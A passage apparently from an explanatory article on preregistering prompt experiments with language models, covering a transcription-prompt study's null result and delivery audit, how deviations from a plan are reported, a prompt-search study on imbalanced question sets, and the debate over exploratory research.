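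Before scoring the full data, they registered four hypotheses and published a hash of the analysis code. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so anyone can check later that the code has not changed. They also disclosed that they had already scored two of the sides while developing the code. Leaving those two out made no difference.

None of the four hypotheses was confirmed. With OpenAI's gpt-4o-transcribe, the full prompt changed the error rate by a median of +0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to +1.0. The output of Google's gemini-2.5-flash was too erratic to support a conclusion, sometimes repeating one passage hundreds of times.

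Cochran and colleagues then audited the delivery of the treatment:

1. They confirmed that the experiment built its prompts with the same code as the real transcription product.
2. They checked in the code that every request to both companies included the prompt.
3. They rebuilt the expected prompt for all 420 records and compared its length with the logged length. Every one matched.
4. They looked for traces in the output. On one person's tapes, the speakers' names appeared as labels only when the prompt supplied them, and so did the rare word "hostler".

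The log recorded only the length of each prompt, so the third step couldn't prove that the text was right. Saving the full prompt or its hash would have settled this with almost no extra effort. Unlike a manipulation check, an audit like this can show that an emotional sentence reached the model, but not that the sentence produced any particular state.

The audit made the null result more credible, but further analysis showed the result's limits. When the researchers later ran four of the sides five more times, the difference between the two arms varied by several points from run to run, more than the 0.6 points they had measured. They also hadn't registered a margin for calling an effect negligible. The prompt did help a little with the words it was meant to help with. For gpt-4o-transcribe, errors on words from the supplied lists fell from 23.7% to 22.0%. Those words made up less than 5%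 of the transcripts, so the gain could lower the overall error rate by only about 0.08 points, and the registered outcome was too coarse to detect it. Researchers who preregister an outcome have to keep it, even if they would choose a better one in hindsight.

### When the plan breaks

Most studies depart from their plan somewhere. The usual advice is to report the departure and, where possible, the result with and without it. Van den Akker and colleagues did this in their study of preregistration. They realized late that some hypotheses made the comparison unfair, so they reported the test both without those hypotheses (p = .96) and as registered (p = .98).

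In the last of the four preregistered studies in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) used a program that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt and keeps the versions that score best. They tested whether searching on a set of questions where 80% of the answers are the same produces prompts that neglect the rarer answer. In one comparison, a small Qwen model got 57.6% of the rarer-answer questions right after a search on such a set and 74.9% after a search on a balanced one.

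In their plan, Xu and Chen promised to publish hashes of every request before the first confirmatory call, but they didn't. Instead, their software saved each request as it ran, and they described the change as harmless in a dated note. After the results were in, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed the study and pointed out that this was a deviation under their own rules, and that any deviation made every claim in the study descriptive. Xu and Chen accepted this and relabeled all of the results, including 5 of 12 claims that had met their criteria, without changing any of the 8,426 numbers in the analysis.

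They were probably right that the missing hashes affected no result, but following the rule anyway makes the rest of their record more believable. Still, the rule should not have treated a late hash the same as a switched outcome. A better plan would classify deviations in advance by whether knowledge of the results could have influenced them. Missing paperwork would have to be disclosed, a change made before anyone saw the data would leave the test confirmatory, and a change made afterwards would make only the affected result exploratory.

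Xu and Chen also note that their standard is lower than that of Thomas and colleagues. A researcher who freezes the rules may still have tuned the experiment to a model that is already available.

### The objection from exploratory work

Researchers learned much of what they know about prompts by playing with models and noticing something odd. Critics worry that preregistration would discourage this, and Cochran and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether it suits exploratory language research. Horton and colleagues went further and questioned whether preregistration has any benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and anyone can rerun it if the result looks doubtful.

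Vaccaro replies that preregistration allows exploration but requires researchers to label it. Vaccaro also compares experiments on models with meta-analyses, which researchers now routinely register because they too can be redone endlessly at almost no cost. Rerunning published code doesn't replace preregistration, because it repeats only the version that worked and leaves out the search that led to it.

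Horton and colleagues still have a point about cheap replication. An independent team can show that a result was due to luck by testing new sentences and new questions, whether or not the original study was preregistered. Several teams did this with emotional prompts. But few findings attract enough attention for anyone to try.

The speed of prompt experiments also weakens the case against registration. In medicine, a confirmatory trial can take years, so requiring one before believing an exploratory result is a serious demand. A prompt researcher can explore freely, register the most interesting result and test it on new questions within a day. Cochran and colleagues' finding about listed words is a good candidate for such a test. They found it after the registered tests had failed, and a new study could register errors on those words as its main outcome.
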